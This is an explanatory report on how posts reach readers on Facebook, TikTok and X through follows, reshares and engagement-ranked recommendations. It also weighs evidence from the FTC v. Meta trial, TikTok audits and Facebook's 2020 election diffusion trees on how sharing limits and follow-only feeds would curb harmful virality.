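# Engagement-Ranked Feeds, Friend Ties and the Control of Harmful Virality

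## How a post reaches readers through follows, reshares and recommendations

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts by other people and organisations. In ordinary speech, a post "goes viral" when very many people see it in a short time. If the post is abusive or spreads a false rumour, how it reached those people matters, because a measure that closes one path may leave the others open.

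Posts have gained new ways to reach readers over the past two decades. Arvind Narayanan (2023) recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for resharing posts in the 2000s. Users saw only what their chosen accounts posted. The reshare button (the retweet on Twitter) then let a post spread from one user's followers to another's, and Twitter relied almost entirely on that design until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the same year the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed selects videos by predicted interest. Facebook and Instagram have since moved towards that model, though nearly every platform mixes the designs.

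### Three routes to a reader

The simplest route is broadcast, in which a post becomes eligible for the feeds of everyone who follows the account that posted it. Its reach depends on the kind of tie. Facebook caps friend ties, which are mutual, at 5,000 per user, but sets no cap on follow ties, which run one way. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, examined about a billion posts that US adults reshared around the 2020 presidential election. The average active adult had 495 friends, while the average Page (the public profile of a business, celebrity or news outlet) had almost 18,000 followers, and CNN's had about 40 million.

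Resharing spreads a post from person to person. A reader passes it to their friends or followers, some of whom pass it on again, creating a cascade. The older research on cascades is about this kind of spread. It includes the threshold model, in which people adopt something once enough of their contacts have.

A platform recommends a post by putting it in the feeds of people it predicts will find it interesting, even if they have no tie to the author.

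The social graph is the whole network of friend and follow ties, so a post can reach a reader through the graph without coming from a friend. For example, someone may see a CNN story because they follow CNN. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish three kinds of post. "Directly connected" posts come from accounts the reader follows, and "unconnected" posts have no link to the reader. In between are "indirectly connected" posts, such as a stranger's post that a friend has liked or commented on. In that example, the reader has no tie to the author and the friend did not reshare the post, but the platform still found it through the graph.

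Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of where Facebook feed views in the United States came from between April and June. Friends accounted for 20.2% of views, groups the reader had joined for 14.6%, and public accounts the reader followed for 14.8%, so these three kinds of tie together supplied about half of all views. Recommendations from unconnected sources made up 36.6%, and the remaining 13.8% was a mixture of minor products and logging discrepancies. The categories do not separate a friend's own posts from those the friend reshared, and they cover all content, most of it harmless.

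### How an engagement-ranked feed is built

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by a model's prediction of how likely the reader is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each one. The large platforms build these feeds in much the same way.

Recommendation systems begin with candidate retrieval, a fast, rough search that picks out a few hundred posts the reader might want, because scoring every post for every reader would take too much computation. This step determines the routes by which a post can reach a reader. In 2020, according to González-Bailón and colleagues, Facebook's feed drew only on a reader's friends, Pages and Groups, apart from advertisements. A stranger's post could appear only if one of those sources reshared it. On YouTube, by contrast, any video can be a candidate.

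Next, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this reader is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, based largely on how similar users responded to similar posts. The probabilities are small. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5 in 100.

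The platform then combines the predictions into one number, using a formula that X (2026) also gives in the published description of its feed:

Score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Let a like have a weight of 1, a comment 5, a reshare 10, and a request to see less of this sort of thing −20. For a certain rumour and a certain reader, the model predicts probabilities of 0.0025, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0005 for those four actions. The rumour's score is

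(1 × 0.0025) + (5 × 0.0015) + (10 × 0.0020) − (20 × 0.0005) = 0.0200

A holiday photograph is a candidate for the same slot. Readers are more likely to like it (0.0060) but less likely to comment on it (0.0010), reshare it (0.0005) or complain about it (0.0001). It scores 0.0140, so the rumour appears above it. If engineers cut the weight on reshares from 10 to 2, the photograph scores 0.0100 and the rumour 0.0040, so the photograph appears first even though readers' behaviour has not changed.

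Facebook has made such a change. According to Narayanan, the formula it introduced in 2018 gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and the company cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020. A formula can also include predictions about the post itself. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a sample formula that also subtracts points based on the estimated probability that a post is clickbait or low-quality news.

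Platforms filter posts both before and after scoring them. They drop posts from accounts the reader has blocked, posts the reader has already seen, and posts that break the rules, and they usually space out posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen.

Ranking differs from recommendation, because a feed can consist entirely of posts from followed accounts and still be ranked by engagement. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it. Following an account makes its posts eligible to appear in a user's feed, but on a busy feed their rank largely determines whether anyone sees them.

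### One post on all three routes

Suppose an account with 2,000 followers posts a false claim that a town's tap water is unsafe. The numbers that follow are again invented.

Of the 2,000 followers, 600 see the post in their feeds, and these are its views by broadcast. Ten of them reshare it, and each reshare brings 70 views from their friends, for a total of 700. Five of those friends also reshare it, which adds 350 views. Meanwhile, early likes and comments have raised the post's predicted engagement, so the platform recommends it to strangers, who account for 3,000 views. Five of the strangers reshare it to their friends, which adds another 350.

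The post's exposure is 5,000 views: 600 by broadcast, 1,400 by reshares and 3,000 by recommendation. Some people saw the claim twice, so its reach, the number of people who saw it, is lower, say 4,300. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* makes the same distinction between "views" and "viewers": a person who sees one post every morning for a week counts as seven views and one viewer. A post needs to fill only half the screen for a quarter of a second to count as a view.

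Researchers do not all define "reach" and "exposure" the same way. In the simulation study *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) define "reach" as the number of simulated users whose feeds receive a message, whether or not they look at it, and "exposure" as the number who do look. Their "exposure" is therefore closer than their "reach" to what Meta calls viewers.

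### What a diffusion tree leaves out

Most research on viral spread uses diffusion trees. The original post is the root of the tree. Each reshare is a further point, or node, joined to the post it came from. The tree's size is the number of reshares. Its depth is the longest distance from the root to any node, and its breadth is the largest number of reshares at any one distance from the root.

Neither depth nor breadth alone separates a broadcast from a chain. A huge broadcast with a single straggling branch has great depth, though nobody would call it a person-to-person success. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed structural virality for this reason. It is the average distance between all pairs of nodes in the tree:

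v(T) = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of nodes, counting the root, and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps on the shortest path between nodes i and j. In a pure broadcast, every resharer is one step from the root and two steps from every other resharer, so the value stays near 2 however large the audience. The value rises when a post passes through many generations of reshares. González-Bailón and colleagues illustrate this with two trees. One has nine reshares, all directly from the original, and a structural virality of 1.8. The other has 99 reshares, a depth of 12 and a structural virality of 7.7. The measure can mislead, because two large broadcasts joined by one long path would also score high, as Goel and colleagues concede.

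The tap-water post has a tree of 20 reshares. Fifteen people (ten followers and five strangers) reshared the original directly and five reshared a friend's reshare, so the breadth is 15 and the depth is 2. If those last five each reshared from a different friend, the structural virality is about 2.3. By this measure, the post looks like a small broadcast. If the same 20 people had formed a single chain, the structural virality would be 7.3.

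The tree does not show that 4,300 people saw the claim, or that 60% of the views came from recommendation. The 3,000 recommended views appear only as five extra nodes, and if those five strangers had not reshared the claim, the views would not appear at all. Because most users read posts but rarely reshare them, González-Bailón and colleagues counted views alongside their trees. They argue that earlier work, which lacked view counts, could miss posts that many people saw but few reshared. Trees also miss anyone who copies and pastes a claim instead of using the reshare button.

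### What counts as harmful

In this research, "harmful content" mostly means false content, usually identified by fact-checkers' ratings. González-Bailón and colleagues use ratings from Meta's outside fact-checking partners, which Meta extended to matching posts. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 were rated false, about 2,000 were rated true, and about 12 million had no rating, so a missing rating is weak evidence that a post was accurate.

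Other studies count anything from an outlet with a record of falsehoods, instead of judging each post. This choice can greatly change the share of false posts attributed to individual users. Users started 89% of the trees that fact-checkers rated false. But they started only 3% of the roughly 16,000 false trees that also came from an "untrustworthy" Page, Group or web domain, meaning one with at least two false ratings. A platform that judged its progress by untrustworthy sources would miss most of the false posts in this data.

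A result for one kind of harmful content may not hold for another. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. The share of views going to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%, a drop of more than a quarter, while the share going to uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81%, or about a tenth. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports a study in which users rated how each tweet made them feel about their political opponents. They felt worse after tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking than after tweets from a chronological timeline. This finding concerns the amplification of divisive content, meaning the exposure a feed gives it beyond what a stated comparison feed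 would have given. It is not a finding about misinformation, since a divisive tweet may be true.

### Two opposite measures with one name

"Graph-based mitigation" covers any measure that acts on the social graph, including the removal of accounts. Two of its main forms have opposite effects on the role of ties. A sharing limit weakens spread along ties, for instance by capping how often people can forward a message or by ranking reshared posts lower. Follow-only distribution confines the feed to accounts the reader has chosen, so posts can reach the reader only through ties.

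Applied in their most extreme forms to the invented tap-water post, with everything else unchanged, they remove different views:

| Source of views | No measure | No resharing | Followed accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to followers | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Reshares that began with followers | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Recommendation to strangers | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Reshares by those strangers | 350 | 0 | 0 |
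| Total | 5,000 | 3,600 | 1,650 |

For a post that spread mainly by resharing, the two measures would rank in the opposite order. In a real feed, fewer reshares also mean less engagement and perhaps fewer recommendations, and other content fills the space left by removed recommendations. A platform can instead leave the routes in place and change the weights in the score, which affects every route.

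The choice of measure therefore depends heavily on how harmful posts now travel, on which there are three main views. The first is that predicted interest has largely replaced friend ties. A US federal court came close to this view in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), ruling that the old wall between social networking and social media "has since broken down". The second, which rests mainly on the Facebook data of González-Bailón and colleagues, is that friend ties and reshares still carry harmful content even where most other content spreads by broadcast or recommendation. Saeed and colleagues hold the third view, that a platform's structure, meaning who can connect to whom and how, determines how much difference the ranking makes.

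## The view that predicted interest has replaced friend ties

On this view, a platform no longer needs to know who a reader's friends are to choose what to show. It can predict the reader's interests from past behaviour and show matching posts from anyone, so most posts now reach people with no tie to the author. For the largest platforms, the best evidence for this view came from an antitrust trial.

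### What the Meta trial revealed

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It alleged that, by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta had protected a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube, because people mostly use all four to watch videos. The judge therefore had to establish how Americans spend their time on these apps, and ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

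The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) relies on Meta's figures for January 2025. Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content, and 7% of their time on Instagram doing so. Most of their Instagram time went to Reels, short videos that an algorithm recommends, and Reels was also the most-used part of Facebook. Friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the posts people saw in Facebook's main feed and 5% in Instagram's. Over the previous two years, friends' share of time had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, while Reels' share had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

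The court gave several causes for this change. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and prediction models became good enough to find an interesting video among millions. Friend lists became outdated as they filled with people the user once knew. TikTok then showed that an app could succeed with almost nothing but recommended videos.

People also post less in public. About one in twenty active Facebook users posts something original in the feed each day. Instagram staff concluded in an internal presentation that ranking was unlikely to explain the decline in friends' posts, and that the app was running out of such posts to show. If they were right, Meta could not bring back the old feed just by changing the ranking weights.

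Two Meta experiments support this view. The company raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some Facebook users and cut it by 20% for others, and time spent on the app hardly changed in either group. It also withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram, and users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) summarises further evidence the court drew from outages and bans. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps, including Snapchat, which the FTC considered a much closer rival. After India banned TikTok in 2020, people there turned to Facebook and Instagram. For many purposes, then, people seem to accept a stranger's video in place of a friend's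 post. The judge described Meta's apps as "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

### What the time shares leave open

The other 83% of time on Facebook includes time spent on posts from Pages and creators that people follow, so it did not all go to strangers' posts. Meta's term "connected content" covers posts from followed accounts as well as from friends. By Meta's count for spring 2026, friends' posts made up about a fifth of feed views, while posts from friends, joined groups and followed accounts together made up about half.

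Time spent also differs from exposure. Someone may watch a video for a minute and glance at a friend's photograph for two seconds, yet each counts as one view. A false claim in a short text post takes very little time to read, so time shares probably understate how often people see posts from friends.

The FTC's more basic objection, in *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), was that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had testified that connecting with friends and family was still one of the core purposes of both apps. The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food. Pet food may make up a growing share of what shoppers buy there, but they still need groceries and still cannot buy them at the pet shop.

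Friends' share of the time someone spends on Instagram can fall even if the time spent on friends' posts stays the same. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a week on Instagram, 20 of them on friends' posts. If Reels then adds 48 minutes and changes nothing else, friends' share drops from 20% to 13.5%, although the person still sees as many of their posts. For anyone trying to reduce harmful exposure, the time spent on friends' posts matters as much as its share of the total.

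The court, however, had evidence that the amount of friend content people saw had fallen, as well as its share. Instagram users with Reels spent less time in the main feed, where they would have seen friends' posts, and friends were also posting less. The FTC's lawyers wrote that Americans view over a billion posts by friends and family on Meta's platforms each day. But Facebook alone has about 240 million active American users, so a billion posts is only about four per user.

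The court's account of how people use these apps is more convincing. But the judge only needed to know what people do with their time to decide which apps compete with one another, so nobody at the trial had to trace how any particular post had spread.

### Three models of spread

Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, offers three models for describing the change. The subscription model relies on broadcast alone, the network model adds resharing, and the algorithmic model relies on recommendation. In the algorithmic model, users may still be able to follow one another, but their follows do not determine what they see.

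Suppose an account with 500 followers and one with 500,000 post the same video. Under the subscription model, the larger account's post has up to a thousand times the audience. Under a pure algorithmic model, the two posts should do about equally well, because the platform chooses an audience for each video on its merits. Narayanan concludes that building a following no longer helps people who make videos for a living, and that a change to the algorithm can wipe out their audience at any time.

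He also warns that the models are idealised, and that on real platforms "the network always matters to some degree". The strong form of the view, that ties have stopped mattering, is therefore hard to defend. Researchers could still test a weaker form, that ties now explain only a small part of who sees what.

One test is to compare videos from the same account, since its following changes little between videos. Narayanan cites a 2022 study that found an account's most-viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as popular on YouTube. Follower counts cannot explain gaps of that size. Either predicted interest or resharing could, because chains of reshares are also erratic. When Narayanan simulated the same post twice on the same network, with users who behaved identically, chance alone made one cascade far larger than the other.

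### TikTok as the test case

TikTok comes closest to the pure algorithmic model. According to testimony in the Meta trial, its users spend more than 70% of their time on the main For You feed and only about 1% in a tab for videos from friends. Fewer than 10% import their phone contacts. Yet in one survey the court considered, 51% of respondents said they used TikTok to watch videos posted by their friends, almost the same proportion as said they used it to watch recommended videos. People's stated reasons for opening an app evidently don't reliably indicate what they watch on it.

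*#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) was an early attempt to measure the role of followers. It examined a prank from June 2020, when TikTok users urged one another to register for tickets to a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay away. Bandy and Diakopoulos collected videos by 616 users who had joined in, plus up to 500 other recent videos from each user, for a total of 80,682. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers had made a video about the rally that was played over 2 million times, although none of that user's other videos had passed 100,000 plays.

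Across the whole collection, the researchers measured the rank correlation between plays and other counts, which is 1 when two lists put the videos in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Plays correlated 0.86 with likes, 0.58 with comments, 0.52 with shares and 0.48 with the author's follower count. The researchers concluded that each video gains its audience separately, mainly through a feedback loop in which engagement brings recommendations, which bring more engagement.

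### Why likes and plays rise together

That explanation is plausible, but the correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence for it. People can hardly like a video that they have not seen, so more plays produce more likes whatever the platform does. In symbols,

likes = like rate × plays

Suppose that TikTok showed videos at random and that one play in ten led to a like. A video with 100 plays would have 10 likes, and one with 100,000 plays would have 10,000. Ranking the videos by likes would give the same order as ranking them by plays, and the correlation would be 1, even though likes had no effect on which videos people saw. In practice, like rates vary, so the correlation would be below 1.

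Causation could also run the other way, with early likes leading the algorithm to show a video to more people. Or a third factor could raise both numbers. A topical joke, for example, may attract viewers from outside the app and also please them. All three processes probably operate at once, and researchers cannot separate them using only final totals. They would need a record of where each view came from, or an experiment that changed one factor and held the others constant.

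The gap between 0.86 and 0.48 has the same weakness. Only people who play a video can like it, so likes would probably correlate with plays more strongly than follower counts do, even on a platform with no recommendations. Follower counts also reflect past success, since a hit video brings its author new followers. Bandy and Diakopoulos acknowledge that they could not tell how many plays came from the For You feed and that their sample was not random. Their data support the more modest finding that an author's follower count was only a moderate guide to the size of a video's audience on TikTok in 2020.

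### What users watched

A later study avoided the problem by starting from the viewers. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, paid 347 TikTok users to request their own records from the company and share them. The records covered 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022. They also showed when each person had followed each account, so the researchers could check whether a tie already existed at the time of each view.

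Only 10.3% of participants' TikTok views were of videos from accounts they followed. The median share stayed around 10% even as the average number of accounts they followed rose from 40 on the first day to about 350 after 120 days of use. If ties had been driving the feed, a nearly ninefold increase should have made some difference to that share. The researchers suspect that TikTok deliberately limited videos from followed accounts.

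The participants watched 44% to 46% of strangers' videos to the end, compared with 38% to 42% of videos from accounts they followed, but they were more likely to like a video from a followed account. A feed that gives more weight to finishing a video will therefore favour strangers, while one that gives more weight to likes will help followed accounts. The strangers' videos were also far more popular across TikTok, with a median of 755,000 plays against 85,000, so participants may have finished them more often because they were better.

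This is the strongest evidence that the view holds for TikTok, but it describes the app as it was more than four years ago. About half of the participants lived in Africa and nine in ten were 34 or younger, so they were hardly typical. A video from an account the viewer did not follow may still have reached them through a tie, for example because a friend sent it.

### The audits of 2026

More recent work shows that TikTok can still build a feed without any ties, but also that follower counts have not become irrelevant.

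Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran test accounts on TikTok's mobile app without giving it access to phone contacts. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking, 44.5% for sports betting and 38% for fitness. In comparison accounts that skipped everything, the same topics made up 8.5%, 1.5% and 1.5% of the feed.

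Because the researchers controlled what each account did, the experiment shows that searching and watching were enough to cause one subject to fill a large part of the feed. Real people also follow accounts, like videos and lose interest, so the experiment does not show how much of their feeds arises in this way.

The team also tested how an account could get rid of a topic, using cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching the videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". On a feed of followed accounts, a user could unfollow the cooks, but this feed gave users nobody to unfollow. When accounts that had been skipping cooking videos began to watch them again, the topic came back in all five runs.

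Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, approached the question from the authors' side. Every hour for most of April 2026, they recorded the public counts on 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, which had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. They wanted to know whether TikTok was hiding one side of a political dispute, but in the process they also estimated how plays grow with followers:

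log(plays) = a + b × log(followers)

If b is 1, ten times the followers means ten times the plays, and if b is 0, followers make no difference. For videos about Trump, b was 0.73, so an account with ten times as many followers could expect about 5.4 times as many plays. For videos about Israel and Palestine, b was close to zero, which fits the algorithmic model well. The Trump result does not fit it well, but it doesn't prove that followers watched the videos, because accounts with large followings may make videos that appeal to more people.

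The study's main result was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts received more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents, yet had no clear advantage in plays per follower. This fits poorly with the simple view that engagement increases reach. But with 31 accounts on one topic and 25 on the other, the study could rule out only moderate to large differences, so it may have missed a smaller effect of engagement.

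Ibrahim and Girmay also show that a large dataset can easily mislead. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, they found a gap in reach between the two sides that had less than a 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ probability of arising by chance, but the gap disappeared when they compared whole accounts. The same caution applies to the 2020 correlation with follower counts, because those 80,682 videos came from only 616 people.

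### What follows for limiting harmful posts

Holders of this view can make a simple argument about mitigation. A measure that weakens ties can prevent only the exposure that travels along ties. If s is the share of harmful views that depend on the affected ties, and e is the fraction of those views that the measure prevents, then the overall reduction is

s × e

Friends supplied about 20% of feed views on Facebook in spring 2026. If harmful posts there spread as posts in general do, a sharing limit that halved those views would remove about 10% of harmful exposure. On TikTok from 2020 to 2022, even blocking every video from followed accounts would have removed only about 10%, and the rest would still have arrived by recommendation. Removing a popular account would also achieve less than it once did if a newcomer with no followers could reach a similar audience with the same rumour.

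The argument is an objection only to measures that weaken friend ties. If it is right, most exposure comes from recommendations to strangers, which follow-only distribution would stop. Changes to the ranking would also affect that exposure.

The formula leaves out knock-on effects, which can be large. In one of Narayanan's simulations for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a post spread by resharing to most of a network. Lowering each user's chance of seeing it by 10% made little difference, but lowering it by 20% cut its reach tenfold, because users who missed the post couldn't reshare it. For posts that depend on chains of reshares, a modest sharing limit might reduce reach much more than the formula predicts.

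The most important objection is that harmful posts may not spread as posts in general do. They are a small part of what people see, so we can learn almost nothing about them from averages. If 2,000 of 10,000 views come from friends and 100 of the 10,000 are of harmful posts, the average share from friends is 20% whether all of the harmful views came from friends or none did. To settle the matter, researchers have to trace the harmful posts themselves, as they did with the Facebook diffusion trees of 2020.

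Recommendation can deliver potentially harmful material without help from friends. Sports betting, one of the topics that Kaplan and colleagues tested, can feed addiction. Betting content rose from 1.5% to 44.5% of the TikTok feed for an account that showed interest in it, even though TikTok's rules restrict gambling content. But betting videos appeal to a lasting interest, which a model can learn from what a person watches. A false rumour about a local event may depend more on someone choosing to pass it on.

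Some friend sharing has also moved to private messages, which these studies could not measure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that people now tend to scroll through recommended posts and then send the ones they like to a friend or a group chat. As early as 2018, Facebook users sent 63 messages for every post. Most messages are presumably ordinary conversation, so that ratio is weak evidence of how often people pass on harmful posts. But if a false video reached one person by recommendation and another twenty through that person's family group chat, a count of feed views would include only the first person. A limit on public resharing would not restrict sharing in the group chat, but a forwarding limit in the messaging app would.

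## The view that friend ties and reshares still carry harmful content

Supporters of this view accept that most of what people see on Facebook arrives by broadcast or recommendation. They argue that false posts are an exception, because ordinary users pass them along in long chains. The main evidence comes from González-Bailón and colleagues, who separated false posts from the rest in Facebook's records of the 2020 US presidential election.

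### The Facebook diffusion trees of 2020

Between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021, US adults reshared about 1.02 billion posts at least once. To protect users' privacy, the researchers examined individual reshare trees only for posts with 100 or more reshares. These posts, about 12.1 million, made up 1.2% of the total but drew 54.5% of the views.

Meta ran the study jointly with academics, paid for it and had its own staff do much of the analysis. The academics took no money from the company for the work, registered their plan in advance and had the final say over the text. They also had better data than earlier researchers. Facebook logs which copy of a post each person reshared, whereas researchers studying Twitter had to infer each post's path from timestamps and follower lists.

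The typical (median) tree in each group looked like this:

| Large trees | Reshares | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 215 | 5 | 125 | 3.1 |
| Political | 214 | 4 | 134 | 2.7 |
| Started by a Page | 244 | 4 | 183 | 2.5 |
| Started by a user | 192 | 9 | 59 | 6.0 |
| Rated false | 247 | 11 | 53 | 7.4 |
| Rated true | 187 | 11 | 47 | 7.5 |

Pages started more than half of the large trees, about 6.5 million. These trees had a structural virality of 2.5, close to the 2 of a pure broadcast, so most people who reshared a Page's post probably got it directly from the Page. A typical false post got about as many reshares as other posts, but over 11 generations instead of 5, with fewer people at each step. The difference remained when the researchers compared only trees of exactly the same size.

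False posts also took longer to build up reshares, though they got far from their source about twice as fast as other posts. They quickly reached friends of friends of friends, but only a few at a time. This contradicts a well-known 2018 study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who found that false news spread faster than true news. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that the platforms' designs may partly explain the disagreement, since Twitter didn't limit followers and Facebook capped friends.

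One of these posts, a block of text claiming that Kamala Harris supported abortion "right up to BIRTH", was reshared 468,000 times. Another, a phone video of a woman complaining that poll workers were handing out marker pens to spoil people's ballots, was reshared 115,000 times.

### Is it falsehood or the author that makes the chain?

Users started 89% of the roughly 114,000 trees rated false, and the table shows that users' posts tend to spread in chains whatever they contain. A user has a few hundred friends, so a post can only spread widely if those friends pass it on and their friends do the same. Much of the difference between false posts and the rest therefore comes from the difference between users and Pages.

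The researchers' regressions, which control for a tree's size, its date and the make-up of the people in it, support this reading. Trees of false posts were still somewhat deeper than others, but trees that started from a Page were shallower, and that association was more than four times as strong.

The few posts rated true also spread in long chains, as the false ones did. Fact-checkers mostly look at posts that seem suspicious, and Facebook helps them choose. Long chains may therefore be typical of the doubtful-looking claims that users pass around, including those that turn out to be correct. A platform that treated a long chain as a sign of falsehood would flag many posts that are not false.

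If users write most false posts and users' posts travel in chains, then false posts travel in chains, even if their falsehood has little to do with it. The reason matters little to someone who only wants to know how false posts travel, but it matters for predicting what would happen after a change. If more falsehoods came from Pages, they would presumably spread by broadcast.

The choice of definition matters here too. Counting everything from an untrustworthy source, instead of only posts that fact-checkers had rated false, would include 7.8% of large trees instead of 0.9%, and those trees grew mainly by broadcast. Many of the extra posts were probably accurate, so the narrower definition seems better. But Meta did not let its fact-checkers rate politicians' own claims on their Pages, so the narrower count would usually miss a false statement that a politician broadcast to millions of followers.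 This makes broadcast look less important than it was.

### How many people saw the false posts

A long chain of reshares does not always reach a large audience. Among large reshare trees rated false, 10.6% of those started by Pages passed 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those started by users. Only 1.4% of the Page-started trees and 0.4% of the user-started trees passed a million.

Users posted so many more of them, however, that their posts still supplied most of the exposure. Before the emergency measures began in October, a false post in this group averaged about 115,000 views if it came from a Page and 49,000 if it came from a user. Suppose that users started 89% of the false trees in that period and Pages started all the rest. Then users' share of the views was

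(0.89 × 49,000) / (0.89 × 49,000 + 0.11 × 115,000) ≈ 78%

The true share was probably a little higher, because some of the remaining trees began in Groups, where false posts drew fewer views. The same calculation also gives a share of more than three-quarters for each later period.

This is good evidence that users' posts were the main source of exposure to known falsehoods on Facebook in 2020, but weaker evidence about the role of friend ties. Users could reshare a post into a Group as well as to their friends, and the published trees do not separate the resulting views. Some views also came directly from the original post, before anyone had reshared it, and a limit on resharing would not have prevented those views.

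### The penalty gap

González-Bailón and colleagues argue that Facebook's own rules led falsehoods to spread through these chains. When fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook ranked it lower and put a warning on it, whoever had posted it. At the time of the election, Facebook also penalised Pages and Groups for repeat offences. If a Page collected two "strikes" within 90 days, or a Group collected three, Facebook showed all its later posts to fewer people. Users faced no such penalty, so someone could share one debunked claim after another without that history reducing the reach of their next post.

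The researchers reason that people who want to spread a claim should prefer to use a Page, because it has the biggest audience. But false posts came overwhelmingly from users, and the penalties are a simple explanation for this.

This is plausible but far from proven. The rule for Pages and Groups did not change during the study, so nobody could compare behaviour before and after. Pages might also post fewer falsehoods for other reasons. A business or a news outlet has a reputation to protect, and most people who believe a rumour do not run a Page with a large following. The posts rated true also count against this account, because they earned no strikes and yet spread through users' chains in the same way.

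Facebook extended its repeat-offender penalty to individual users in May 2021, soon after the data end. If the earlier lack of a penalty for users was the cause, false posts should have depended less on chains from then on. González-Bailón and colleagues propose testing this by comparing the periods before and after the change, but no one appears to have published the comparison.

Even if the argument is only partly right, a platform that penalises one route may move harmful posts to another. If it measures only the route it targeted, it can overestimate how much it has reduced total exposure.

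### What happened when Facebook "broke the glass"

Facebook had prepared 63 emergency "break the glass" measures for the election. Meta refused to give the academics details, saying that publicity could make the measures less effective in future. The academics instead built a timeline from a leaked congressional memo, press reports and the journalist Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*.

One measure, the "virality circuit breaker", slowed only links to unfamiliar outside websites that might contain misinformation. It began on 9 October 2020 and ended, according to the memo, on 10 December. Most users' posts contained no links, and the measure would not have affected the text about Kamala Harris.

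Other measures dealt more directly with reshare chains. On 5 November, two days after the vote, Facebook began to demote posts by users who had shared several debunked claims in the past 30 days, which closed the penalty gap for about four weeks. It also reduced the distribution of posts spreading through long reshare chains. Around the same time, it limited how many people a user could invite to a Group, stopped new comments on threads with a lot of hate speech and reduced the distribution of low-quality publishers. Staff withdrew many of the measures in early December and restored some after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

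The researchers divided the study into four periods to match:

| Period | Average reshares per false tree | Average views, false posts by users | Average views, false posts by Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October: before most measures | 770 | 49,100 | 115,100 |
| 9 October to 10 December: measures in force | 495 | 28,400 | 65,600 |
| 11 to 31 December: many withdrawn | 572 | 34,000 | 54,900 |
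| January 2021: some restored | 534 | 26,000 | 43,500 |

The figures for users' posts fall, rise and fall again as the measures start and stop, while the figures for Pages fall throughout. Whatever changed in December therefore seems to have helped users' posts in particular. The median false post by a user stayed between about 15,500 and 18,000 views throughout. The swings came from the few posts that drew very large numbers of views, as one would expect from measures against runaway spread.

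The number of false posts changed much more than their average size. Between 1 July and 1 December, the daily count of new large trees fell by about 30% overall, by about 70% for political posts and by about 90% for false posts. Large false trees received about 50 million views a day at the start of July and close to zero just before the election. Their views jumped the day after the election, dropped again in late November and rose in December, when the number of large false trees grew roughly tenfold.

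The timing of the emergency measures does not fit well enough for them to explain all of this. Most of the fall came before 9 October, when the first period of intense measures began. The researchers suspect that Facebook had made other changes that it did not disclose. The jump after election day also happened while many measures were in force. Either the measures were badly matched to the new rumours about fraud, or there were suddenly too many rumours for Facebook to keep up with.

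According to *Broken Code*, as González-Bailón and colleagues quote it, a Facebook system for deleting or restricting prominent posts that broke the rules stopped working in early November. Engineers did not realise their mistake until mid-January, by which time it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts. This failure may have caused some of the rise that seems to result from withdrawing the measures.

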